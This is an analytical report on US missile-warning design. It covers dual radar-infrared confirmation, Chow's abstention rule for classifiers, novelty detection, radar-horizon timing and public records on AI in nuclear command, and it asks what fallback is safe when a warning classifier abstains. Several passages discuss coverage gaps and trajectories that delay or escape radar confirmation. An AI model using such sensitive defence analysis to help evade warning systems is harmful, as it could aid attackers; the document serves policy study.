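# Radar and infrared confirmation of missile attack as the fallback for a classifier that abstains

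## Missile warning, classifiers and abstention

The United States watches for missile attack with satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors and ground radars that detect objects in flight. Because the two rely on different physical effects, a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one should be less likely to cause a false reading in the other. US officials therefore look for a report from both before they treat a warning as confirmed, an arrangement specialists call dual phenomenology.

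Fixed software rules and human analysts do most of the work of interpreting missile-warning sensor data today. A classifier, which is a model that learns from examples to assign an event to a category such as "missile launch" or "no launch", could take over part of it. Engineers can also build a classifier that abstains, meaning that it gives no verdict on an event it cannot classify reliably. Something else then has to supply the verdict, and the procedure that does so is the fallback. Missile warning seems to have a fallback already, which is to wait for the radar when the infrared classifier abstains. It is not obvious that this would be safe, because radar has been used to check an infrared verdict, and after an abstention there is none to check.

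### What the two sensors detect

A ballistic missile burns its motors for the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase, and then coasts through space until it falls back into the atmosphere. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told senators at a hearing in March 2025 that infrared satellites can track missiles in the boost phase because the rockets burn very hot, and that the military also needs to keep track of them once they coast (U.S. Strategic Command, 2025). Because the satellite looks down on the launch area, its report comes early. The report gives a position, a time, a brightness and how these change from moment to moment. A large fire or sunlight glinting off high cloud can also be bright in the infrared, so brightness alone does not show that a missile has been launched.

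A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. It measures an object's distance and direction, and software can use a series of these measurements to calculate the object's path and where it will come down. Radar does not depend on the object's heat, but the horizon limits what it can detect. For a radar on the ground, an object at altitude *h* first comes into view at a ground distance of *R* × arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. An object 100 km up comes into view about 1,100 km away, and one 1,000 km up about 3,400 km away. An intercontinental missile may start 8,000 km from its target, so a radar near the target cannot detect it during boost, only after it has climbed and covered a good part of the distance. Radars in forward positions such as Greenland reduce this delay but do not eliminate it.

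The satellite detects a missile's plume, and the radar detects an object later in flight rather than observing the plume again. Someone has to match the radar track to the plume to determine whether both come from the same flight.

### From detection to notification

The three steps of missile warning are detection, discrimination and notification. In detection, a sensor registers something that stands out from the background. Discrimination, the hard part, is deciding whether that something is a missile, and whether it belongs to an attack, a test or a satellite launch. (Missile-defence engineers also use the word for the narrower job of telling a warhead from a decoy.) Notification carries the result to command centres and from there to national leaders.

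The US Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system joins these steps. Its automated algorithms combine the raw feeds and analyse them to characterise a possible threat, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, judges whether North America is under attack, and the president decides how to respond.

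A warning chain is one kind of sensor together with the processing, software and people that turn its data into a verdict. The reader is the part of the chain that interprets the data, and it can be a learned model, a set of fixed rules or a human analyst. The infrared and radar chains have different sensors, but they can use the same reader.

### Two errors and a threshold

A classifier in the infrared chain would take the measurements of an event and produce a probability for each of its categories. In the simplest case there are two categories, launch and no launch, and *p* is the probability of a launch. The designers set a decision threshold, and the classifier reports a launch whenever *p* exceeds it.

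A classifier that gives a verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a launch verdict when nothing has been launched, and a miss is a no-launch verdict on a real launch. A miss leads to a missed attack if the launch is part of a real attack and the rest of the system also fails to confirm it. Raising the threshold for a launch verdict reduces false alarms but increases misses, and no threshold eliminates both as long as some harmless events resemble some launches.

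The right threshold depends on how harmful each error is. If *p* is the probability of a launch, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss, then reporting a launch has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and reporting no launch has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Reporting a launch has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is one half if the two errors are equally harmful. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is one tenth, and the classifier should report a launch on quite thin evidence. People who worry mainly about surprise attack will want a lower threshold than people who worry mainly about accidental war, and more training data will not settle that disagreement.

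### Chow's rule

A classifier that uses a single threshold must classify every event, even when *p* is almost equal to the threshold. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on the machine reading of printed characters, gave the standard treatment of classifiers that can abstain in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and an abstention cost *d*, some amount between 0 and 1. Call the probability of the most probable class *m*. If the classifier answers, it should name that class, since any other has a greater chance of being wrong, and its expected cost is then the chance of error, 1 − *m*. If it abstains, the cost is *d* whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when 1 − *m* ≤ *d*, which rearranges to

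*m* ≥ 1 − *d*.

That is the whole of Chow's rule: answer only when the most probable class has a probability of at least 1 − *d*.

If *d* = 0.05, the designers consider twenty abstentions as bad as one wrong answer, and the classifier answers only when it is at least 95 percent sure. An event with a launch probability of 0.97 gets the verdict "launch", because the expected loss is 0.03 for answering and 0.05 for abstaining. An event at 0.90 gets no verdict, because the expected loss for answering would be 0.10. An event at 0.02 gets "no launch", with an expected loss of 0.02. With two classes, the classifier therefore abstains whenever the launch probability is strictly between 0.05 and 0.95. If its probabilities are right, it will be wrong on at most 5 percent of the events it answers.

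In missile warning, a false alarm and a miss would hardly carry the same penalty. If the penalties are *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a miss, the classifier should output "launch" when *p* is at least 1 − *d*/*F*, output "no launch" when *p* is at most *d*/*M*, and abstain in between. If *F* stays at 1 and *d* at 0.05 but *M* is 10, the upper threshold stays at 0.95 and the lower one drops from 0.05 to 0.005. The classifier then dismisses an event only when the probability of no launch is at least 99.5 percent, so it will abstain on many events that it would have dismissed under equal penalties.

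Textbooks treat *d*, the penalty for abstaining, as a given, but in a warning chain it is harder to set because it must account for both the minutes lost while the event waits and the fallback's mistakes. If the fallback is wrong on a tenth of the events it inherits, and the penalty for a mistake is 1, then the penalty for abstaining is at least 0.10. A classifier tuned to 0.05 would hand over events that it should have answered itself.

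### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can have two quite different reasons to abstain, and Chow's rule covers only one.

An event is ambiguous when it resembles two known classes. A rocket carrying a satellite and a rocket carrying a warhead can produce much the same plume in their first minute, so a classifier trained on many examples of both may put the odds near even. Its probabilities then fall in the abstention band, and it abstains as intended. An event is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data. The probabilities for a novel event often fall outside the band, and an example with invented numbers shows why.

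A simple classifier might measure only peak brightness, *x*, on an arbitrary scale. In the training data, harmless hot spots and launches are equally common, and brightness follows a bell curve centered on 2 for hot spots and 6 for launches, each with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of a launch (the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) as 4*x* − 16. At *x* = 4, halfway between the clusters, the log-odds are zero and *p* is one half. With *d* = 0.05, the classifier abstains for readings between about 3.3 and 4.7, where the two clusters overlap.

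A reading of 30 is 24 standard deviations above the average launch and far from any event in the classifier's training data. The log-odds of a launch are 104, so the classifier computes a probability of "no launch" of about 1 in 10^45. Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers instead of abstaining, and it is more confident than it is about any real launch it trained on.

The arithmetic is correct. The classifier compares how well "launch" and "no launch" explain the reading. Both explain a reading of 30 very poorly, but "launch" explains it far better than "no launch" does. The calculation discards the poor fit of both because the probabilities of the known classes have to add up to 1. Chow's rule is the best possible rule if every event belongs to one of the known classes and the computed probabilities are the true ones. A new kind of event breaks the first assumption and usually the second.

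Catching novelty takes a separate test that measures how unusual the input is, whatever its class. This test is called a novelty detector or, in the machine-learning literature, an out-of-distribution detector. In the example, it could flag any reading more than four standard deviations from both clusters. It would flag the 30 but pass the 4, which is ambiguous but not unusual, since it lies only two standard deviations from each cluster. The two tests catch different events, so a careful design needs both. Even together they leave a gap, because a novelty detector can measure strangeness only in the features it receives. Both tests would pass a new kind of object as an ordinary launch if its brightness happened to be 6.

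Novelty is a practical problem in missile warning. Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so any classifier would have to learn about one from test flights, satellite launches and simulations. The weapons are also changing. Whiting told the senators in the same hearing that current US systems "are optimized against traditional ballistic missiles", and not against the variants that other countries field today. He was speaking of sensors and tracking, not classifiers, but a classifier trained on data from traditional missiles would have the same bias.

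What the radar can contribute also depends on why the infrared classifier abstained. If the classifier could not distinguish a satellite launch from a missile, the radar can help by measuring the object's path, which differs between the two. The radar is less certain to help when the object is wholly new to the classifier, because it may also be new to the radar chain.

### What the public record shows about AI in US warning

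Public accounts say that the software now used to process missile-warning data follows fixed rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that early-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. They cite a 2024 background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which came out of a February 2025 workshop of 30 policy specialists, similarly reports that the United States uses "classic AI", meaning programmed rules, to fuse data from several command centres for tactical early warning. Both accounts are secondary, though they agree.

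Saltini and colleagues explain that a rule-based warning system automatically generates an alert when the processed data cross a preset limit, for instance when they show a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Such a system cannot abstain. It issues no alert for an event under the limit, so it treats a puzzling event as "no launch", just as it does a plainly harmless one. A classifier that could abstain would at least separate those two cases.

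The closest thing to a documented use of machine learning is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture for operators. Mishra and Reiner, relying on a 2021 news report, list it among machine-learning uses and say it speeds up threat assessment. They do not say that it decides whether a hot spot is a missile, which is a different task from combining sensor data.

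Beyond that point, the sources are inferring. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into nuclear command systems has begun, and they assume that warning systems will use AI to combine sensor data, cut false positives and confirm threats faster. They acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and that they have "connected the dots". Their evidence is only loosely related to missile warning. It includes OpenAI's agreement to let researchers at US nuclear weapons laboratories test its models, and Anthropic's work with the government to evaluate the nuclear risks of its own models. Neither project involves reading satellite or radar data. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious, concluding that the United States is "likely exploring" machine learning and deep learning, but that much of the existing command system is too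 old to run modern AI in operations.

Official statements fit the cautious view better. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, sent the Senate a written statement dated 26 March 2025. He promised that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The second phrase suggests that most of the adoption was still to come. The passage appears under a heading that also covers cybersecurity, and much of it concerns detecting intruders in networks. Cotton also committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Missile warning exists to inform the president, so the commitment would cover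 a classifier in a warning chain and presumably its fallback too.

Congress had addressed early warning a few months before, in the annual law that sets defence policy. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records legislators' opinion that AI and machine learning offer opportunities to strengthen "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". This is closer to Cotton's cybersecurity than to discrimination, so it is not clear support for AI that identifies missiles. The same section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It sets no standard for how accurate a warning classifier must be or what should happen when one cannot decide.

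A year later, the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2026 act would have required the Pentagon to speed up work on an information-fusion platform that uses AI to detect threats and give early warning across missile-defence systems. Negotiators left the requirement out of the final text, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* records that the act became law on 18 December 2025. The platform may still be in development, since the Pentagon can develop software without being told to by Congress, and the draft's demand to "accelerate" implies that some work was already under way. Such a platform could produce a fused verdict, a single judgement that software computes from several sensors' combined data. That design differs from one in which two separate chains check each other.

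The 2026 record adds little detail. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, spoke at the command's annual deterrence symposium and listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside the modernization of nuclear command and control. He did not say AI would be used in missile warning. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Any new provision on warning would naturally go in the fiscal 2027 defence act, which faces what Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls an "uncertain and politically complicated future".

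None of these sources describes a classifier that abstains in US strategic warning. Classified programs may differ, but nobody is publicly known to have built such a system, so the question of whether radar could safely stand in for the classifier is about a proposed design.

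## What dual phenomenology requires and where it cannot be met

The most detailed public description of dual phenomenology is in SI 534-16, a STRATCOM instruction on detecting missile launches and nuclear explosions. STRATCOM issued it in September 2011 and released a redacted copy in November 2018, after a freedom-of-information request from the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation. Peter Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) goes through the 111-page document and quotes much of it. Hayes warns that a later version of the instruction may have replaced this one and that the equipment may have changed, but he thinks the basic design still applies.

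### The definition in official documents

The instruction defines "warning coverage" as the warning system's capability "to provide dual phenomenology detection of ICBM and SLBM launches". (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile and an SLBM is a submarine-launched one.) Warning coverage depends on separate ratings for the infrared system and the radars, each based on how much of a defined threat area that system can observe. Red means less than 25 percent, yellow 25 to 74.9 percent, and green 75 percent or more.

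The colours rate each system separately, but dual confirmation is possible only where the two systems' coverage overlaps. If infrared covers a share *a* of an area and radar covers a share *b*, the overlap is at most the smaller of the two and at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that sum is negative. Two systems that each cover 75 percent are both rated green but might overlap on only half the area, and two at 50 percent, both rated yellow, might not overlap at all. Hayes quotes no rule for combining the ratings, so two greens do not show that dual coverage is green. The share of an area covered can also differ from the share of likely launches covered, since a small gap over a missile field matters more than a large one over empty ocean.

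The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), a Pentagon guide to the US nuclear arsenal, comes closer to an ordinary definition. It describes "two independent information sources using different physical principles", gives radar and infrared satellites as the example, and adds that both are "associated with the same event". The two reports therefore have to come from different kinds of sensor, neither of which depends on the other, and they have to concern the same event. If a satellite detects a large fire while a radar tracks a piece of orbiting debris, the reports do not confirm each other, even though both are accurate and come from independent sensors using different physics.

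The handbook does not define "independent." Two systems will both be wrong as rarely as people hope only if their errors are unrelated. The most obvious reading, that the systems use separate equipment, does not guarantee this.

### Safeguards that resemble it

US missile warning has several other paired arrangements. Each catches some kind of error, but none can replace a second kind of sensor.

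In stereo coverage, two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. This lets software locate the missile in three dimensions and gives some protection against a fault in one satellite. SI 534-16 requires stereo coverage of an entire area of interest before the infrared system can count as green there for regional warning. But both satellites measure heat, so a fire bright enough to cause a false detection on one may well cause one on the other.

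To protect the message, the warning system sends the same event report over a fast link that might not survive an attack and a slower one that should. When the fast copy arrives, a processor at the correlation centre must find and delete the slow copy so that the centre doesn't process the report twice. The instruction also describes an error called a double release, in which one station issues a single missile event under two track numbers and must then cancel one of them. Anyone counting messages would mistake either duplicate for a second report.

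Two-action release protects against slips by requiring an operator to take two separate steps, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. A site commander may reduce this to one step in a crisis. Hayes warns against confusing it with the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. A second button press adds no information about the event, and a second person looking at the same screen adds only a second opinion on the same data.

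Sensor fusion is the easiest to confuse with dual phenomenology because it also uses both kinds of sensor. Suppose each chain's classifier puts the probability of a launch at 0.90. Under Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.05 for abstaining, both abstain. If a launch was as likely as not beforehand and the chains' errors are independent, fusion multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 from each chain to get 81 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.988, so the fused verdict is "launch". Under the same assumptions, a strong result from one chain can override a doubtful one, since 0.9999 from infrared and 0.30 from radar combine to about 0.9998. Both calculations are correct, but the two chains did not both report a launch in either case.

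Matching a radar track to a plume also combines data. Saltini and colleagues describe processing centres that correlate satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms. But people can still compare the two judgements after matching, whereas fusion gives them a single verdict. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* makes a similar point about China, whose interest in fusing different kinds of sensor data could undermine any practice of dual phenomenology there.

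### How binding the practice is

Descriptions of dual phenomenology disagree about how strict it is. Much of the disagreement arises because they refer to different acts. A missile report can lead to at least four acts: an operator notifies the command centres, a commander assesses whether an attack is under way, officials hold an emergency conference with the president, and the president decides whether to launch.

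One kind of sensor is enough to trigger a notification to command centres. SI 534-16 says that the sensor system or its operator can send one when a signal resembles a missile launch. It also says that some of these reports will be wrong, because the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

Saltini and colleagues appear to contradict this. They write that the United States issues an alert only after at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat, so radar or aircraft would have to verify a satellite's detection first. Taken literally, this would keep command centres from hearing about a distant launch until the missile came into a radar's view. At the end of the passage they cite the handbook's chapter on nuclear command and control, but the handbook does not go that far. They probably mean a higher level of alert that follows the first notification.

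The evidence that dual phenomenology is actually required is strongest at the assessment stage. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the units that run the sensors, states that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". SI 534-16 requires strategic warning to be unambiguous, so an infrared report alone fails the standard, however clear it looks.

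A commander who cannot meet the standard does not have to stay silent. The directive describes what the squadrons and their equipment do, and the sentence about the satellites does not order a commander to withhold an assessment until the radar reports. The handbook is milder still. It says that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and give an assessment the highest credibility. The assessment rests on the sensor data and on the NORAD commander's judgement of whether those data are valid. Hayes thinks the insistence on unambiguous information is often "misleading if not delusional", because real information usually arrives degraded.

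The relevant source for the conference is *On the Precipice* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on modernizing nuclear command by Peter L. Hays, who is not the Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute. Hays calls dual phenomenology a "requirement", but on the same page he says that indications from the infrared satellites alone "might be sufficient to wake the President". The two statements are compatible because waking the president begins a conversation, while the requirement concerns how much trust a warning deserves. The remark about waking the president is weak evidence of actual procedure, because Hays cites no rule for it and makes it in passing, before asking how officials should weigh data from newer and less rigorously certified satellites.

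It is still plausible. An unnecessary call to the president does little harm compared with a call that comes ten minutes too late, so the threshold for calling should be low, much lower than the threshold for launching nuclear weapons.

Dual phenomenology does not legally bind the president. The handbook says that using nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation, and that the president weighs many factors and the advice of senior officials. It does not list confirmation by two sensors as a precondition. Hays describes three possible policies: launching once there is unambiguous confirmation of a large attack, waiting until the first weapons have exploded, and riding out the whole attack before responding. The United States deliberately leaves it unclear which it would follow. Dual phenomenology matters most under the first policy and very little under the last. Classified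 procedures may be stricter, but the public information supports treating the practice as a standard for confidence in a warning. Advisers would presumably tell the president if a warning had not met that standard.

### Regional warning accepts more false reports

The same instruction sets a different standard for theatre warning, which protects troops and bases within a region from shorter-range missiles. Because flight times there are so short, theatre commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. The assurance is that troops will hear about a missile, not that there is one. Commanders prefer the fastest possible report to an unambiguous one, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

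The policy makes sense because a false alarm may send soldiers into a shelter for a few minutes, while a miss may kill them. The rules on reporting errors reflect the same priorities. If an operator fails to release a report on a missile that meets the criteria, the instruction classes this as a "mission failure". If a station releases a false report, it has to send a cancellation at once and correct the mistake in a voice conference.

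Theatre and strategic warning are formally separate systems, but both use the same infrared satellites and receive data from the main satellite ground station in Colorado. Hayes worries that a regional error could now spread quickly through a centralised system, whereas the looser arrangements of the 1980s might have contained it. Sharing data is also a problem for a classifier, because thresholds that suit a shelter order would be far too permissive for strategic warning, even if the satellite measurements were identical.

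### How long the second confirmation takes

Public sources describe the beginning and end of a missile's flight better than the middle. Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, ground radars track the missile in mid-course, and an ICBM can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and "only minutes" for submarine-launched ones. Neither source gives the time at which radar would confirm the launch. STRATCOM redacted its ten measures of theatre warning performance, which Hayes says relate to criteria such as the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology.

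A radar cannot help until the missile rises above the radar's horizon. The calculation below finds when that happens, using the horizon formula given earlier. It assumes a round Earth that does not rotate and a missile on the path that needs the least speed for its range. The ICBM flies 8,000 km and climbs to about 1,260 km, and the submarine-launched missile flies 2,000 km and climbs to about 460 km. The calculation allows two extra minutes for the ICBM's boost phase and one for the submarine-launched missile's.

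| Minutes after launch | ICBM, 8,000 km | Submarine-launched missile, 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch (Cortino and Murphy) | Within minutes | Within minutes |
| Missile rises above the horizon of a radar halfway along its path | About 6 | No such radar assumed |
| Missile rises above the horizon of a radar near the target | About 17 | About 3 |
| Impact | About 30 | About 13 |

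The flight times agree roughly with the published figures. The radar times are lower limits, because a real radar does not search down to the horizon, and tracking the missile and matching the track to the infrared report take more time.

For the ICBM, how early radar can confirm the infrared report depends mainly on where the radars are. A radar halfway along the path can start tracking the missile about 24 minutes before impact. If the only radar is near the target, tracking can't start until about 13 minutes before impact, and the infrared report is the only evidence for most of the first half of the flight. The United States has forward radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain.

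The submarine-launched missile poses a different problem. A radar facing the right way could detect it soon after the satellites do, but only about ten minutes remain for the tracking, the assessment, the conference and any decision. An attacker could make this worse by sending the missile on a lower, faster path. A missile that never rose above 100 km would cover nearly half of the 2,000 km before it came over the radar's horizon.

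### Where a second confirmation may never come

SI 534-16 defines warning coverage only for ICBM and SLBM launches. A green rating therefore does not cover weapons that fly differently, some of which are hard for radar, infrared sensors, or both to detect.

A rocket launches a hypersonic glider, so infrared satellites can detect the launch. The glider then flies inside the atmosphere, far lower than a ballistic warhead in mid-course. At an altitude of 50 km, it would come over a radar's horizon about 800 km away, and at 3 km per second it would cover that distance in about four and a half minutes. A cruise missile flying 100 metres above the sea comes over the horizon at roughly 36 km, which leaves a little over two minutes at 250 metres per second. A cruise missile's engine also gives off far less heat than a large rocket, so there may be no infrared report for the radar to confirm. Hayes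 calls it "dubious" that a warning system focused on ballistic missiles can provide early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

Radar coverage also varies by direction. Space Operations Command says its seven ground radars provide complete polar coverage, and the shortest routes from Russia cross the Arctic, but coverage to the south is weaker. Hays notes that the United States closed two southern-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia, and that the equipment from Texas went to Alaska. He connects the gap to China's tests in July and August 2021 of a fractional orbital bombardment system, a weapon that enters orbit and comes down before completing a full circuit, which lets it approach from an unexpected direction. Infrared satellites would probably detect such a launch, but if no radar faced the weapon's path, the confirmation rule would not be met even if both warning chains were working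 perfectly.

The infrared side can fail too. General John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, called the current infrared satellites "big, fat, juicy targets", and Hays lists Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons, cyber intrusions and electronic warfare among the threats to them. Without the satellites, the first warning of the ICBM in the table would come from radar, at about 6 minutes with a forward site or 17 without one, and only intelligence or some other sensor could confirm it. Failures on the ground can also disrupt infrared warning. SI 534-16 includes procedures for a catastrophic failure of both main ground stations, after which operators would follow preset rules for releasing reports and pass them on by voice. STRATCOM redacted how this would work.

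Other sources can sometimes fill a gap. Saltini and colleagues mention aircraft with their own sensors, and the handbook says that intelligence can corroborate sensor data. The United States also has instruments for detecting nuclear explosions, mostly on GPS satellites. These use different physics from the radar and infrared sensors that warn of missiles, so they would provide a real second confirmation, but only after the first weapon had gone off.

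Missing coverage also changes what a silent radar means. Suppose the radar reports a real attack with probability *c* and gives a false alarm with probability *f* when there is no attack. Silence then multiplies the odds of a real attack by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*). If *c* is 0.95 and *f* is close to zero, silence cuts those odds by a factor of about twenty, which is strong reassurance. If the missile is still below the horizon, or is coming from a side that no radar faces, *c* is zero and silence gives no reassurance. The value of *c* may also be lowest during a real attack, because a competent attacker would try to blind the sensors first. An officer who has one infrared report and no radar report needs to know what the radars could have detected on that particular path by that minute, which a colour rating for a whole threat area does not show.

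## What happens to the confirmation rule when a classifier abstains

The confirmation rule requires a verdict from each chain, so when a classifier abstains, one verdict is missing. A complete fallback must specify who or what will assess the event in place of the classifier, which data they will use, and how many minutes they will have. Waiting for the radar leaves all of this undecided for the infrared chain, and once the radar reports, someone still has to decide how to interpret the missing verdict.

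### Missile warning has no safe resting state

Many machines can stop without doing much harm. If a railway signal fails, it turns red, the train stops and the passengers arrive late. Engineers call this design fail-safe. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its controls must be fail-operational, meaning they have backups that keep it flying.

In missile warning, as with the airliner, either default can cause an error. Staying silent during a real attack means missing it, and sending an alert when nothing is happening may produce a false confirmation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) describe a similar conflict in controlling the weapons themselves, the "always/never dilemma": nuclear forces must always carry out a leader's valid order and must never act without one. They also give a hypothetical example of a bad default. A headquarters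 loses contact with several early-warning sensors, perhaps because of a technical fault, and an AI system wrongly flags the loss as a likely attack. A leader who trusts that warning might escalate even though no sensor has detected a launch.

Parts of the warning system can stop safely. Hayes quotes a provision of SI 534-16 that lets a regional station shut off its own reporting if a fault keeps producing false reports, which is reasonable as long as other stations still cover the region. Regional warning as a whole also comes close to having a safe state, because a needless order to take shelter does little harm. But no response to a report that could lead to a nuclear launch is similarly harmless.

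"Safe" therefore has to mean something other than stopping. Turner (1969) suggests one definition in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Turner's example is a hypothetical system that had to warn of an attack by 20 missiles with a probability of at least 0.95 and give no more than two false warnings a year. He could allow that many because the warnings only put forces on alert, and any larger step needed corroboration from another system. More drastic responses would have stricter limits.

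A fallback is safe for a given act if, on the events where the classifier abstains, its rates of false confirmation and missed attack both stay within the limits for that act. The same fallback could be safe for calling an emergency conference but unsafe for advising the president to launch. No such limits appear to be public for US strategic warning.

The limit on missed attacks may be looser than people expect. Turner argued that raising the warning probability from 0.95 to 0.99 would add little to deterrence, since an attacker who faces odds of 19 to 1 against surprise is already in a bad position. He left open whether 0.8 would be enough. His argument assumes that the attacker cannot choose when the warning fails, but an attacker could do so by knowing which plumes made the classifier abstain and that the system treated abstention as "no launch".

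### What an abstention removes

The damage from an abstention depends on where the classifier sits. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) suggests that AI could speed up analysis at the satellite and radar data sites before the results reach NORAD, and that AI at NORAD could fuse the two data streams with other intelligence. A classifier at the data sites would be part of the satellite chain, the radar chain, or both, while one at NORAD would work on merged data. A classifier could also run alongside the chains in an advisory role.

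| Position of the classifier | What its abstention removes | Separate verdicts left |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one chain | That chain's verdict | One |
| Inside both chains | One chain's verdict, or both | One or none |
| On merged data, after both chains have given verdicts | The fused verdict | Two |
| Advisory, beside the chains | An opinion | Two |

Hruby and Miller give the example of software that compares a new infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place. This software would be part of the infrared chain. If a classifier did this job and abstained, the satellite data would still be available, but the infrared chain would have no verdict for the radar to confirm, even if the radar reported a launch.

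When the radar and infrared chains each use a classifier, both classifiers can abstain on the same event. If each abstained on 5 percent of events, and the abstentions were independent, both would abstain on one event in 400. An object that was new to both could make this far more common. The default matters even more here, because if the system treated each abstention as "launch", it would confirm an attack that neither classifier had detected.

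A classifier on merged data does less harm when it abstains. The officer loses the fused verdict but still has separate verdicts from the radar and infrared chains, and can still apply the confirmation rule. This works only if each chain's data is also interpreted separately. Developers might remove that step once the fused classifier proves more accurate, and then a single abstention would leave the officer with no verdict. A fused verdict can also make it hard to trace a detection back to one type of sensor, as the Jamestown Foundation notes, so each chain would have to record its verdict before the data is merged.

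An advisory classifier does even less harm when it abstains. Jaganath Sankaran proposed one in a 2019 article that McDonnell and colleagues cite. His system would present the case that no launch was happening when people were overwhelmed by fear of one. If it abstained, the officers would lose a dissenting view but still have both the radar and infrared verdicts.

In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership, and the operator on duty can argue through a separate channel that it is an error and should go no further. If the operator has no opinion, the warning presumably stands. Officers used to a classifier flagging false alarms might likewise take its silence for agreement, so an advisory classifier should report when it is abstaining.

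Dual phenomenology, the rule that both radar and infrared must confirm an attack, can serve as the fallback unchanged if the classifier works on merged data or acts as an adviser, because the separate radar and infrared verdicts are still available when it abstains. If the classifier is part of the radar or infrared chain, the rule cannot serve as the fallback, because it needs a verdict from that chain.

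### The one-chain case in numbers

The rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose each chain reports a launch on 1 percent of harmless events and misses 2 percent of real attacks, the two chains' errors are independent, and the rule requires both chains to report a launch.

When both chains give a verdict, a false confirmation requires two simultaneous false reports, so its probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, one hundredth of the probability of a false report from either chain alone. The rule confirms a real attack only if both chains detect it, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The probability of a missed attack is therefore 0.0396, almost twice that of either chain alone. Now suppose that the infrared classifier abstains.

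| Treatment of the infrared verdict | False confirmation | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier answers | 0.0001 | 0.0396 |
| Abstention means "no launch" | 0 | 1 |
| Abstention means "launch" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A second reader decides from the infrared data | 0.0003 | 0.069 |

If abstention counts as "no launch", the rule cannot confirm an attack when the classifier abstains, so in those cases it never confirms falsely but misses every real attack. Nobody would choose this deliberately for strategic warning, but a programmer could easily do so by accident, by writing software that does nothing until it has a launch message from both chains.

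If an abstention on the infrared side counts as "launch", it confirms any launch the radar reports, so the error rates are those of the radar alone. The display might still show two chains in agreement, which would be worse than showing only one, because the officer would believe that the warning had met the confirmation standard.

In the last row, the infrared data goes to a second reader, either an analyst or different software. This reader is less accurate than the classifier usually is, with a false-launch rate of 0.03 and a miss rate of 0.05. The probability of a false confirmation is 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and the probability of a missed attack is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069.

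If the second reader has a false-launch rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, the probability of a false confirmation is 0.01 × *f* and the probability of a missed attack is 0.02 + 0.98 × *m*. The other two treatments are special cases of this one. Treating abstention as "no launch" is equivalent to using a reader who always answers "no launch" (*f* = 0, *m* = 1), and treating it as "launch" is equivalent to using one who always answers "launch" (*f* = 1, *m* = 0). Both defaults discard the satellite's measurements because one piece of software could not classify them, so the fallback has to replace the classifier with another reader and keep using the satellite's data.

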